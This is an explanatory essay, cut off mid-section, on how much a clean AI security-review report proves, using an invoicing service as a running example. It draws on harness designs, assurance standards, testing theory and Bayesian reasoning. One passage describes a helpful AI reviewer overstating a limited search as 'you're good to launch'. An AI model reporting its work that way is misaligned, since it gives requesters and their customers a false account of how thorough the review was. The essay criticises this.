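# When an AI security review finds nothing: what a clean report is worth

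## What does a clean security report claim?

A security review is a search of software for flaws that an attacker could exploit. Companies have long hired specialist firms to read the code or attack a running copy of it and report what they find. In 2026, AI models do much of the same work, cheaply enough that people who would never have hired a firm can ask for a review. Some reviews end with a list of flaws, while others end with a brief statement that the reviewer found nothing serious. That second result is a clean report, and the person who asked for the review, the requester, has to decide whether to rely on it.

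The owner of a new online invoicing service is in that position. Small businesses will use the service to send bills and collect payments. The program has 40,000 lines of code, and the owner has no security staff. A week before opening, the owner gives an AI model access to the code and asks whether the service is safe to launch. The model answers, "I reviewed the code and found no serious vulnerabilities." How much the owner learns from this answer depends on what the words mean and what the model did before writing them.

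### The terms, in one small service

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the system's owner meant to prevent. Suppose the invoicing service numbers its invoices, and a customer's browser fetches one by putting its number in the web address. If the program checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that invoice 1043 belongs to that visitor, then any customer can type 1043 and read a stranger's bill. Similar flaws have gone unnoticed in real shops for years. *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, an account by GitHub's security researchers of their own AI reviews, describes one in Spree, a program for running online shops. A visitor with no account could collect the addresses and phone numbers of guest customers by counting upward through the record numbers.

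A reproducer is an input or short program that triggers a reported flaw. For the invoice flaw, it might be a ten-line script that logs in as one customer, requests another customer's invoice and prints it. The owner can run it without understanding the code.

Severity is a rating of how much harm a flaw could do, and reviewers set it in different ways. Mozilla rates a flaw "high" if ordinary browsing can trigger it and "moderate" if it also needs unusual and complex steps from the victim, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla doesn't wait for a working attack before rating a flaw high, partly to avoid overlooking a real danger. The security firm Trail of Bits gives each flaw two scores, one for what could happen and one for how hard the flaw is to reach. Its *Every part of the report does a job* explains that a medium-severity flaw that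 is easy to reach can outrank a critical one that is hard to reach. In the invoicing service, a flaw that lets someone read strangers' bills is serious on any scale, while an error page that reveals the database's version number probably isn't. Somebody chose the threshold between the two, and the owner can't tell where it is from the word "serious" in the model's answer.

A review's scope is the code, configurations and kinds of attack it was meant to cover. A model could read all 40,000 lines of code without seeing the settings of the cloud storage that holds the invoice PDFs.

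A reviewer's performance can be measured by recall, the share of the flaws present that the reviewer finds, and precision, the share of the reported flaws that are real. If the invoicing service contains five vulnerabilities and a review reports four flaws, three of them real, recall is three out of five, or 60%, and precision is three out of four, or 75%. The two vulnerabilities that the review did not report are misses. The owner can work out precision by trying the reproducers, but can't work out recall because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a real service contains.

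A clean report has no findings, so its precision can't be computed. Its recall for serious flaws is zero if the service contains any, and undefined if it contains none. The search therefore either missed every serious flaw or correctly found none, and the owner reads the same report in both cases.

### How an AI review runs, and where flaws drop out

A more thorough way to get a review than pasting code into a chat window is to run the model in a harness, which is software that feeds the model code, gives it tools and collects its findings. GitHub, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI all offer harnesses with broadly similar steps. They map the code, propose possible flaws, try to refute them, and report the ones that weren't refuted. A real flaw can be lost at any of these steps, and the report may not show that it was.

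The flaw can also be missed before the first step. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has two security functions with similar names. According to the developer's blog nikiforovall.blog (2026), one reads only the programmer's pending changes, with a single prompt, and finishes in a minute or two. The other runs seven types of agent through six phases over whatever scope the user picks. If the invoice flaw dates from last spring, an owner who chooses the quick function gets a review that doesn't cover it.

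GitHub's harness first has the model map the program by splitting it into components. For each one, the model lists the points where outside data comes in, the web addresses a visitor can call, and what an ordinary user is supposed to be able to do. The last item matters most because it determines what counts as a flaw. For example, a function that runs any command a user types is a serious flaw in an invoicing service but intended behaviour in some developer tools. Errors in the map carry into later steps. If the model records that "staff may view all invoices" but misses that "staff" includes each customer's own employees, the later steps will treat the invoice flaw as intended behaviour. Anthropic similarly warns users of its scanning plugin that they may supply notes about their system, but a wrong statement "can hide a vulnerability". The plugin also takes into account information about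 trusted users in the project's README file. On its lowest effort setting, it skips the map when it scans a codebase.

*Proposing candidates.* Next, the model suggests where flaws might lie. GitHub places few limits on this step, but it tells the model to leave out low-severity issues and those that need an unrealistic scenario, such as misconfiguration. Other harnesses narrow the search before the model starts. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, used one that begins with a fast pattern match, which picked out roughly 150 files from a larger production program as starting points for the model. The model can find a flaw in a file the pattern match passes over only if it reaches that file without being directed there. More instructions don't necessarily help. Peter Stöckli of GitHub's team told Zorz (2026), in *Too many instructions can hold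 back AI security audits*, that it is now possible to overprompt a model and limit its creativity.

A scan's findings also depend partly on chance. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran every configuration twice on the same code, and an average run recovered 68 to 91% of the confirmed security flaws that the same model found over both runs. Anthropic tells its users that two scans of the same code can produce different findings. So a second scan might not have given the owner a clean report.

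A second pass then tries to refute the candidates. In GitHub's version, the model starts afresh and is told that the candidates are speculation and that it may well conclude there is no problem. To keep a candidate, it must give file names, line numbers and a realistic attack. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a stronger test, in which the system tries out promising candidates in an isolated environment before the user sees them. These checks exist because models used to produce many plausible but false findings, each of which took someone an afternoon to deal with.

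The filter is strict, though. Across some 40 repositories, GitHub's model suggested 1,003 possible issues and kept 139. The researchers merged duplicates, which left 91, and checked those by hand. They did not hand-check the 864 suggestions the model had rejected. They wondered whether such a strict design would discard real flaws, and its later successes reassured them. Those successes show that real flaws can pass the filter, but not how many real flaws it rejected.

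Galea Curmi and Wilde did make such a count. In their harness, each model re-examined its own findings, and they went back to 1,232 reports that the models had explicitly rejected. Later review judged 680 of them, more than half, to be real defects. They point out that this figure overstates the loss, because a model often rejected one copy of a finding and kept another. With duplicates removed, the models had kept 3,979 real findings and rejected 455 others, about one in ten of the total. (These totals include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws.) Losing one in ten is tolerable when the output is a long list, but if a service has a single serious flaw, rejecting it produces a clean report.

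The last step is writing up, when the reviewer chooses which findings to include. Of GitHub's 91 surviving findings, the researchers rejected 20 as false and 52 as too minor to matter, and reported 19. When they later had the model do some of this sorting, it removed about half of the minor findings but downgraded a couple of borderline flaws that they had thought worth reporting. In Anthropic's managed version of the service, customers can state how their software is deployed and which risks they accept, and Claude uses those statements in deciding what to flag. If the owner of the invoicing software once marked "customers can see each other's data" as acceptable, thinking of colleagues inside one firm, the invoice flaw could be left out of the report.

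All of these second passes take candidate flaws as their input. They make the reported flaws more trustworthy, but they add no evidence about code where the model proposed no candidates.

AI security reviews can still find many serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the 423 in a single release, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. Two of the bugs that Mozilla describes from this work had been in the browser for 15 and 20 years, in code that people and other tools had searched repeatedly. GitHub's team has reported more than 80 vulnerabilities with its harness. Josh Aas (2026), who writes on software security and memory safety, doubts that human researchers would now do better at reducing the flaws in a body of code. The Mozilla and GitHub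 figures count only the flaws that were found, so they can't show how often such reviews miss flaws that are known to be there.

### Two readings of "no serious flaws found"

The owner can read the model's sentence as a report about the search, meaning that the model looked at certain files, in certain ways, for a certain time, and found nothing serious. The owner can also take it as a claim that the code has nothing serious in it.

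A report that a model found nothing can be true even when the claim that the code has no serious flaws is false. A model that opened one file and stopped could truthfully report that it had found nothing, even if the service had many serious flaws. The claim about the code is false if there is even one serious flaw anywhere in it, including in the parts the model never opened. A reviewer is in a good position to know what it did, but to know that the code is free of serious flaws, it would have to know that it had overlooked nothing, and it can't demonstrate that the way it can demonstrate a flaw.

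The owner is likely to take the stronger reading, because "Is it safe to launch?" is a question about the service and the owner treats the reply as an answer to it. The qualifications are then lost one at a time, without anybody lying. Suppose the owner ran Anthropic's plugin on only the login code and the public interface. The full report has a section on what the scan did and did not examine, and a separate file records the code version and the effort setting. The chat summary mentions no serious findings in the login code and the public interface. The owner tells a business partner that the AI found nothing. A month later a prospective customer asks about security, and the owner replies that the service passed an AI security review and has no known vulnerabilities. The customer isn't told the scope, date or effort setting of the review, and will probably not think much about the word "known".

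Financial incentives encourage this. *Misinterpreted* (2025), by the security testing firm Include Security, opens with a client's complaint: "I can't show this to my customers! I need a clean report!" The firm counts its clients' customers among the main readers of its reports. Those customers had no say in the scope of the test and may never see the terms the testers worked under.

Still, a search that finds no vulnerabilities can sometimes justify concluding that the code has none. Someone who opens the fridge and sees no milk may fairly conclude that there is none, because milk in a fridge is hard to overlook. The conclusion is as good as the search, so better reviewers make it more tempting and more reasonable, but it is still an inference. Aas guesses that well-resourced projects could use AI to remove perhaps as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. He allows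 that the count could in theory reach zero, "though you probably couldn't know if you got there". Mozilla, after its 423 fixes, does not claim to have found everything.

### How human reviewers word it

People who sell reviews faced this problem long before AI was used for reviews, and much of their paperwork is meant to prevent confusion between the two readings.

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission and report how far they got. NIST (2008), the US standards agency, advises organisations to settle the scope and limitations of a security assessment during planning. Include Security lists several such limitations that may explain why a test turns up little: a narrow scope, a budget that covered only one week on a very large application, no source code, testers who weren't very good, or a client who didn't supply test accounts for every kind of user. Missing accounts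 matter in the invoicing service, because a tester with only one customer's account has no second customer's invoices to try to read. Include Security considers a zero-finding report from a short, constrained test less informative than a thorough test that found real flaws and explained them.

Trail of Bits states on a report's cover how much effort the review took. Its sample report lists four engineers and ten person-weeks, and the firm calls the effort figure the most important number for weighting a finding. It also says most firms leave the figure out, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. The figure seems at least as useful for weighting an absence of findings, since finding nothing in ten person-weeks means more than finding nothing in an afternoon.

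According to Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a reference page for software testers, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre holds that a penetration test should check whether an organisation's own way of finding vulnerabilities works, much as an outside audit checks a finance team's work. The test should not be the main way of finding them. The invoicing owner has no security staff whose work a test could check, so the AI review is the owner's whole security effort.

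Accountants have worked out the wording of such claims in the most detail. When they vouch for something other than past financial statements, such as a company's emissions figures or internal controls, they follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It has two levels of assurance, each with its own form of sentence for stating the conclusion.

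For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion in positive form. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives the model wording "in our opinion, the management assertion on XYZ is reasonably stated". For limited assurance, the accountant runs fewer tests or uses smaller samples, and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The accountant then states the conclusion in negative form, saying that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate that the assertion is materially misstated. Neither level is a guarantee. The IAASB notes that reducing the risk to zero is very rarely possible or worth the cost, partly because accountants test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

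The two forms match the two readings fairly closely. "Nothing came to our attention" describes the result of a search, while "in our opinion it is reasonably stated" is a claim about the thing examined, made by someone who has done enough work to support it. The IAASB also recognised that the negative sentence is nearly uninformative on its own. Limited assurance can range from a little better than inconsequential to just short of reasonable. The report must therefore summarise the work behind the conclusion and state that the assurance is substantially lower than a fuller engagement would have given.

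"I found no serious vulnerabilities" is worded like a limited assurance conclusion, but it lacks the summary of the work and the warning about its depth that give such a conclusion its meaning. Under the IAASB's rules, an accountant could not issue that sentence alone. The plugin's full report comes much closer because it includes a coverage section and a record of effort. If the model adds "you're good to launch", as a helpful assistant easily might, it moves to a positive conclusion based on the same work.

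The AI reviewer could do better than the accountant at measuring how often it misses something. The IAASB calls the chance that an accountant's procedures overlook a misstatement "detection risk", and it treats assessing such risks as a matter of professional judgment rather than precise measurement. A model's detection risk can be measured by running it a thousand times on code with known flaws. A one-line answer doesn't include that figure. It also leaves no room for the accountant's remaining option. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law allows. If an owner handed over only half the code, the equivalent would be for the model to answer that it had not seen enough to judge.

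## Why can a reported flaw be checked when a report of none cannot?

If the AI had found the invoice flaw and supplied the ten-line script that demonstrates it, the owner could run the script and see a stranger's bill. That would prove the flaw was real, even if the model was unreliable, had been lucky, or was wrong about everything else in the code. A clean report from the same model comes with nothing the owner can run to check it.

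Showing that a service has a flaw takes less evidence than showing that it has none. An attempted attack includes what the attacker sends and in what order, which account the attacker holds, and what the database contains at that moment. The service has a flaw if at least one possible attempt does harm, and it has no flaws if every possible attempt is harmless. These claims are exact opposites, so the same facts about the code decide both. But one harmful attempt is enough to show that the service has a flaw, while even a million harmless attempts don't show that it has none.

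### Dijkstra's multiplier

In the best-known statement of the difference, Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". People usually quote the remark without the calculation behind it.

Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Each number can take 2^27 values, so there are 2^54 possible multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Anyone who tests the circuit from outside can therefore try only a tiny sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases.

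Dijkstra wanted all of those multiplications to be right, even though the machine would perform only a negligible share of them in its lifetime, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will have to do. The case is even stronger for security. Ordinary customers of the invoicing service ask for their own bills, and nearly every request it receives may go well, but an attacker looks for one that goes badly.

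A larger system is also less likely to be free of flaws. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N parts is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability roughly p^N. If a service has 400 parts and each is 99% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99^400, which is under 2%.

Dijkstra thought a program could still be shown to be correct. A black box can only be sampled, so anyone who wants to be convinced has to look inside and reason about how it works. In *Structured programming*, he repeated his remark about testing and concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

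Dijkstra's remark about testing doesn't count directly against an AI reviewer's verdict, because the reviewer reads the code. It might have traced every route by which a bill can reach a browser and correctly concluded that none of them leaks. But the owner gets the verdict without the reasoning, and can only sample the review by asking about particular files. A formal proof, by contrast, puts the reasoning into a form that a computer can check.

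### Refutable and confirmable

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, worked out what this asymmetry does to claims about security. The argument starts with the set of all systems that will never suffer a bad outcome, such as a break-in. When a system suffers one, everybody can see that it lies outside the set. No observation can place a system inside the set, because the break-in may simply not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and those fifteen years don't show that the password is secure. (A deadline removes the difficulty. If someone predicts a break-in before the end of December, the owner can check in January.)

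Nobody can refute advice of the form "you must do X to be secure", whether it is good or bad. Refuting it would require a secure system that doesn't do X, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. However, one successful attack on a system that does X refutes the claim that X is enough for security.

A vulnerability exists whether or not anyone ever exploits it, so a claim that a system has none is about what can happen rather than what will. Herley finds that such a claim faces the same obstacle as a claim about the future, since nobody can observe that something cannot happen.

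Redefining "secure" as a property that people can establish doesn't help much. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot discuss a password that counts as secure if it withstands 10^14 guesses. People can establish that it does, but to conclude that nobody will break into the account, they have to assume that attackers can't make more guesses than that. No observation can verify an assumption about what attackers cannot do.

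So some claims can be refuted but not confirmed. Here is how this applies to three claims about the invoicing service. Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, in addition to the password.

| Claim | Could one observation establish it? | Could one observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The service has a serious flaw | Yes, a working reproducer | No |
| The service has no serious flaws | No | Yes, a working reproducer |
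| No such service is secure without two-factor login | No | No |

A clean report is therefore falsifiable if the owner reads it as a claim about the code, since any customer who opens a stranger's bill has refuted it. Much security advice can't be refuted. Herley points out that such advice piles up, because a newly discovered attack can justify adding a precaution but no observation can justify removing one. If the AI adds to its clean report that the staff must change their passwords every 90 days, the owner will never find out from experience that this was a waste of time.

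### Checking a reproducer by machine

The owner recognises a stranger's bill on sight, but flaws in browsers and operating systems are harder to recognise. Researchers who test models on these flaws must check thousands of inputs meant to trigger them. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 344 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the engines that run web pages' programs in Chrome and Firefox. For each vulnerability, the model gets the flawed source code, the names of the files to examine and the type of flaw, and has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers it. The researchers build each program with extra checks that make it stop and print a description when, for example, it misuses memory, so a successful input causes a recognisable crash.

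The easiest way to grade an input is to run it on the flawed version and accept any crash. Six combinations of model and tool tried the 344 flaws and had 581 successes under this rule. By the researchers' final count, 117 of those were wrong because the input had crashed the program through something other than the flaw in question.

Many benchmarks therefore run the input on the repaired version as well, and accept it only if the crash goes away. If repairing a flaw stops the crash, the flaw probably caused it. But this rule rejected 204 of the 464 real successes. In some cases the repaired program ended with a harmless error that the rule didn't count as a clean exit, and in others the testing equipment failed. Sometimes the repaired program still crashed because the repair had left a closely related bug in place. One input for a Linux flaw produced the right crash on the flawed version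 and none on the newest version, but the rule rejected it because the version in between still had the related bug.

Lee and colleagues added the newest version as a third run and had a language model compare the output of all three with a description of the flaw. The model marked 455 inputs as successes, 451 of them correctly, and missed 13 others, for a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.2%. The researchers could work out the recall because an input that never crashes the flawed version can't have triggered a memory flaw, so they had to inspect only the other 132 rejected inputs by hand.

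When a flaw is first found, the owner has no repaired version to compare against. Once someone writes the repair, the script should print the stranger's bill when run on the old version and get a refusal when run on the new one. But all these methods need an input to run, and a reviewer who reports nothing doesn't supply one. The best performer in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, failed on 143 of the 344 flaws, though all 344 were definitely present.

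### What a working reproducer leaves open

Even a correct reproducer can make a flaw look worse than it is if it runs with an administrator's powers, because an attacker who must first become the administrator has much less to gain. In an earlier round of the same test, Lee and colleagues ran all the Linux inputs with those powers. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 73 flaws that an ordinary user should be able to exploit, but when they replayed its inputs as an ordinary user, 49 of them no longer worked.

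People have to decide how much a reported flaw matters, as the maintainers of curl found in November 2026. Billions of devices use curl, a program and code library, to transfer data over the internet. Anthropic's Mythos model had gone through 178,000 lines of its code by early May, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). In the autumn the project also joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source software for security flaws. On 5 November it received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. Each came with a written report and a reproducer, and many came with a proposed repair. The scanner rated one as medium severity and 44 as low.

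Stenberg, who leads the curl project, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he passed the reports to his colleagues over several days to soften the blow. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

Stenberg thought the reports were good but labeled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of them, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. Part of that gap exists because curl had been gradually raising its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities. With a lower threshold, the same 45 reproducers would have yielded more than five vulnerabilities.

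A reproducer shows how the program behaves but not whether the behaviour matters, which depends on who could cause it, what they would gain and what the owner meant to prevent. The maintainers had to make that judgement 45 times, from reports that Stenberg found excessively long. When he wrote, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed, and he thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. An owner of invoicing software who had no security staff would have found these judgements harder to make.

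The contrast between the two kinds of report is less clear-cut than the invoice script suggests. Checking reported flaws takes real work, but that work is finite. Curl's maintainers received 45 claims and reached a verdict on each. If someone had asked the scanner only for serious flaws, a clean report would have been correct by the maintainers' own ratings, even though the code had 41 real defects.

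### Searching a room for a rhinoceros

Philosophers have long objected to the slogan that nobody can prove a negative. Smith and Heck (2009) discussed it on a website where philosophers answer questions from the public. Smith recalled that Bertrand Russell asked the young Ludwig Wittgenstein to admit that there was no rhinoceros in the room. Wittgenstein refused, even after Russell looked under all the desks and found none. Smith thinks Wittgenstein was being obtuse, because of course people can establish that a room contains no rhinoceros. Heck added that, outside mathematics, people can rarely "prove" a positive either.

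Heck's point also applies to software. A crash can come from a bug other than the one reported, so even a reproducer doesn't strictly prove the reported flaw. Showing that a flaw is present and showing that none exists differ in how much evidence they require, and showing that none exists requires very little when there is little to search.

Hales (2007) gives an example of such an argument in *You Can Prove a Negative*: if unicorns had existed, there would be evidence in the fossil record; there is no such evidence; therefore unicorns never existed. The owner can reason in the same way: if the service had a serious flaw, the review would have found it; the review found none; therefore the service has none. This argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the first premise, which assumes that the AI reviewer's recall for serious flaws is 100%.

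That premise is hard to doubt for a rhinoceros in a room or milk in a fridge. The room has few places to look, anyone can list them all and check each at a glance, and everyone knows what a rhinoceros looks like. The premise is nearly as safe for some software. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a programmer's newsletter essay about Dijkstra's remark, notes that testing does prove correctness where someone can try every possible input. A function that takes a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and an ordinary computer can try them all in minutes. But if that test took 12 minutes, the same test for a function that takes two such numbers would take nearly 100,000 years.

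Testing can show that a flaw is absent if the inputs can be grouped. If a programmer can prove that a function treats every member of a group alike, one test per group is enough. Suppose the invoicing service answers requests at 60 web addresses and has four kinds of account. A script can try all 240 combinations, each time asking for a record that belongs to another company. If all 240 requests are refused, and the code handles bill 1043 as it handles every other bill, the owner has shown that no account can read another company's records just by asking for them at these addresses.

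That is useful, but much narrower than "no serious flaws". It doesn't cover accounts that are halfway through deletion, pairs of requests that arrive at the same instant, or the cloud storage that holds the PDFs. The owner could add each of these to the search once somebody had thought of it.

However, some flaws are of kinds nobody has thought of. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of Markup, a picture-cropping tool that Google added to Android phones in 2018. Markup marked part of the picture as cropped but left the data in the file, so a user who cropped a credit card out of a photo could still reveal the card by sharing the photo. Researchers noticed this in 2023. Until then, a reviewer could have searched Markup for every flaw on a long list and missed this one because it wasn't on the list.

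### What the theorems imply

Two ideas from theoretical computer science often come up in this argument, and it is easy to draw too much from them.

Rice's theorem applies to properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written. Unless every program has such a property or none does, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. The invoicing service can show why. For any program P, we could write a version of the service that runs P to the end and then shows every visitor all the bills. That version leaks only if P finishes, so a perfect leak detector could tell, for any P, whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

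The presence of a flaw is easier to check than its absence. If some input triggers a flaw in a finite time, a computer that tries every input, running each for longer and longer, will eventually find it. If there is no flaw, the computer may run forever without establishing that. Rice's theorem, a related result, doesn't by itself explain this difference, because a perfect detector of flaws would also be a perfect detector of their absence.

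The theorem also leaves room for practical work. It rules out any single method that works on all programs, but the owner has only one program to check. An analysis may return "don't know", or allow false alarms in order to miss nothing. Böhme, who lists Rice's theorem among the fundamental limits of security analysis, says that such limits have never stopped progress in practice, though he warns that too many false alarms can hide the real flaws. A real computer also has finite memory, so in principle somebody could list all its possible states, though in practice this would take far longer than Dijkstra's 10,000 years.

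NP and coNP concern finite searches, so they fit real software more closely. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. coNP is the class where every "no" has such a certificate. Consider the question "Is there an input of at most 1,000 characters that makes this service show a stranger's bill within a million steps?" If the answer is yes, the input itself is the certificate, and a computer checks it by running the service for a million steps. A reproducer is a certificate of this kind. If the answer is no, the obvious evidence is a list of every possible input with the result of running it, which is far too long to check. If NP and coNP differ, as complexity theorists have long expected, no system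 of short certificates can cover every program that is free of such inputs.

Many particular programs can still have a short certificate that a flaw is absent. Saying that 8,053 is prime is also a claim of absence, since it means the number has no divisors other than 1 and itself, and mathematicians have known since the 1970s that every prime has a short certificate. The certificate is even simpler for a program that can't read bills from the customer database because it has no access to that database. Complexity classes describe the hardest cases, and programmers can often write code that avoids them. A short certificate can also be hard to find, as Mozilla's long-hidden Firefox bugs show.

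### Improving by counterexample

Böhme argues that searching a large system for flaws is worthwhile even if no search can establish that it has none. He compares this to fishing, where nets are useful even though some fish will slip through any net. He also argues that claims about security should advance through refutation. He draws this idea from Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories advance this way, and Imre Lakatos, who held much the same about mathematics.

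His procedure is to protect the system with some method, then look for an attack that still succeeds. The next steps are to repair the system, work out why the method missed that attack, and change the method so that it catches the most general version of it. The search for attacks then starts again. Suppose that a month after the clean report, a customer reads another customer's invoice. Fixing the page repairs the service, but to repair the review, the owner has to find out why the model missed the flaw. Perhaps it noted that staff may view all invoices without checking which company's staff. The improved review would check which company's users may open each kind of record, and would cover the quotes, receipts and customer lists again.

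Böhme (2025), in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, also treats security as a matter of degree, in terms of what a successful attack costs. His example is a phone maker whose first model is broken within two weeks by a "jailbreak", an attack that removes the maker's restrictions. The maker repairs the hole, a new jailbreak appears, and this goes on for two decades. None of the defences was ever complete, but a foothold that was once enough for a jailbreak is now only the start of a year's work. Böhme argues that a system with many published flaws can be more secure than one with none, because a lack of published flaws may only mean that nobody had a reason to attack.

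This loop suits a phone maker better than the invoicing owner because it depends on people finding counterexamples. Many skilled people try to break into a famous phone, but hardly anyone examines a new service with forty customers, so its first counterexample may come from a criminal. Böhme would have companies pay outsiders to report flaws, which helps if the owner can afford it. Herley's complaint about precautions that pile up also applies to the loop. Each attack adds something to the review, and no observation ever shows that an addition has become useless, so the review grows longer and more expensive.

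The loop also never establishes that there are no flaws. Böhme hopes that defences will eventually reach a point where nobody can find another counterexample with reasonable effort. A search that stops there has still found nothing, but the owner would know how much effort people put into trying to break the service before they gave up.

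## How much should a clean report change what the reader believes?

A clean report can give the owner reason to think serious flaws in the invoicing service are less likely, but it can't prove there are none. How much less likely depends on how suspicious the owner was beforehand and how likely the review was to report a serious flaw if the service had one.

### When a failed search counts

A clean report would be worthless if the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" were true. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used the slogan in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The astronomer Carl Sagan used it against people who concluded that there is no intelligent life on other planets because nobody had found any.

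Sagan was objecting to the argument from ignorance, which means accepting a claim only because nobody has disproved it. Textbooks usually list it as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that some versions are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, works out when such an argument succeeds. Suppose you look for bear tracks in the snow around your cabin and see none. You are more likely to see tracks if a bear has visited than if none has, so seeing none should lower your estimate of the chance that one visited. The slogan is therefore false whenever you were not already certain and your search was more likely to turn something up if there was something to find.

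The second condition can fail. Someone who never looks outside sees no tracks whether or not a bear came, and so learns nothing. Stephens also imagines a friend at the cabin who covers up any bear tracks, so clean snow is equally likely either way. Similarly, in an AI review, the model may never open the file with the flaw, or a second pass may reject a real flaw that the first pass proposed.

Stephens points out that this argument shows only that the probability should fall, not by how much. It should fall a lot if the search would almost certainly have succeeded, and hardly at all if the search would probably have failed anyway. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* illustrates this with a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper smells nothing, wonders whether their nose is working, and sniffs a mandarin to check. They can be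 confident that the shop has no durians only once they smell the mandarin. The owner can test the AI in a similar way, by measuring how often it notices flaws that are known to be present.

### The sum for one serious flaw

Three numbers determine what the owner should believe after a clean report. Let p be the chance, before the review, that the service has a serious flaw. Let r be the chance that the review reports a serious flaw if there is one, and c the chance that it gives a clean report if the code is sound. (c is less than 1 because a reviewer sometimes raises a false alarm.) By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a serious flaw after a clean report is

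p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c]

Suppose r is 0.7, c is 0.9 and p is 0.6. Of 1,000 services like the owner's, 600 have a serious flaw, and the review misses it in 180 of them. The other 400 are sound, and 360 of those get a clean report. That makes 540 clean reports, of which 180 are wrong. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 60% to 33%.

Now suppose the owner wrote the service in a hurry and p is 0.9. Of 1,000 such services, 900 are flawed, and 270 of those get a clean report, as do 90 of the 100 sound ones. The chance of a flaw after a clean report is 270 in 360, or 75%. This owner is probably exposed, although the first owner got the same report from the same reviewer and is fairly safe.

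The calculation is quicker with odds. A clean report multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − r)/c, which is one third here. Odds of 3 to 2 become 1 to 2, and odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1.

Doctors met the same problem early in the covid-19 pandemic. In *Interpreting a covid-19 test result*, Watson, Whiting and Brush describe a London GP with a cough and fever whose swab comes back negative. They assume that the test detects 70% of infections and correctly clears 95% of uninfected people. They put his chance of having covid before the test at 90%, given his symptoms and his job. After the negative result it is still 74%, and a second, independent negative would lower it only to 47%. They advise him to stay at home. Psychologists call it base-rate neglect when people look only at the test result and ignore the starting probability. The owner does this by reading "no serious vulnerabilities" without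 asking how likely they were before the review.

That starting probability is often high for software. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, did a similar calculation for programs that pass a long series of tests. They considered it implausible that a program in many fields had any real chance of being free of defects before testing, though simple software built under very strict quality controls might. If someone starts out certain that a program has a fault, no number of passed tests can change that. An owner is concerned with serious security flaws rather than all defects, so p can reasonably be lower, but the clean report doesn't give a value for it.

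Under the formula, a clean report is worthless if r equals 1 − c. The reviewer is then as likely to report a flaw in sound code as in flawed code, so a clean report doesn't change the odds. For example, a reviewer that always answers "no serious flaws" has an r of 0 and a c of 1. Its reports carry no information, even though it is right about every sound program.

The reviewer is described by two numbers, r and c, and r usually matters more. With p at 0.6 and r at 0.7, raising c from 0.9 to 1 lowers the chance of a flaw after a clean report only from 33% to 31%. If c stays at 0.9, that chance is 54% when r is 0.3 and 8% when r is 0.95. Filters that reviewers use to remove false findings can therefore make a clean report less reassuring. Suppose a filter removes every false alarm but also loses one in ten of the real flaws the reviewer found, so that r falls from 0.7 to 0.63. Reported flaws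 become more trustworthy, but the chance of a flaw after a clean report rises from 33% to 36%.

### When there may be several flaws

So far we have treated the service as either having a serious flaw or not, but real services may have several. Under one standard assumption, the number of flaws a review finds doesn't indicate how many it missed.

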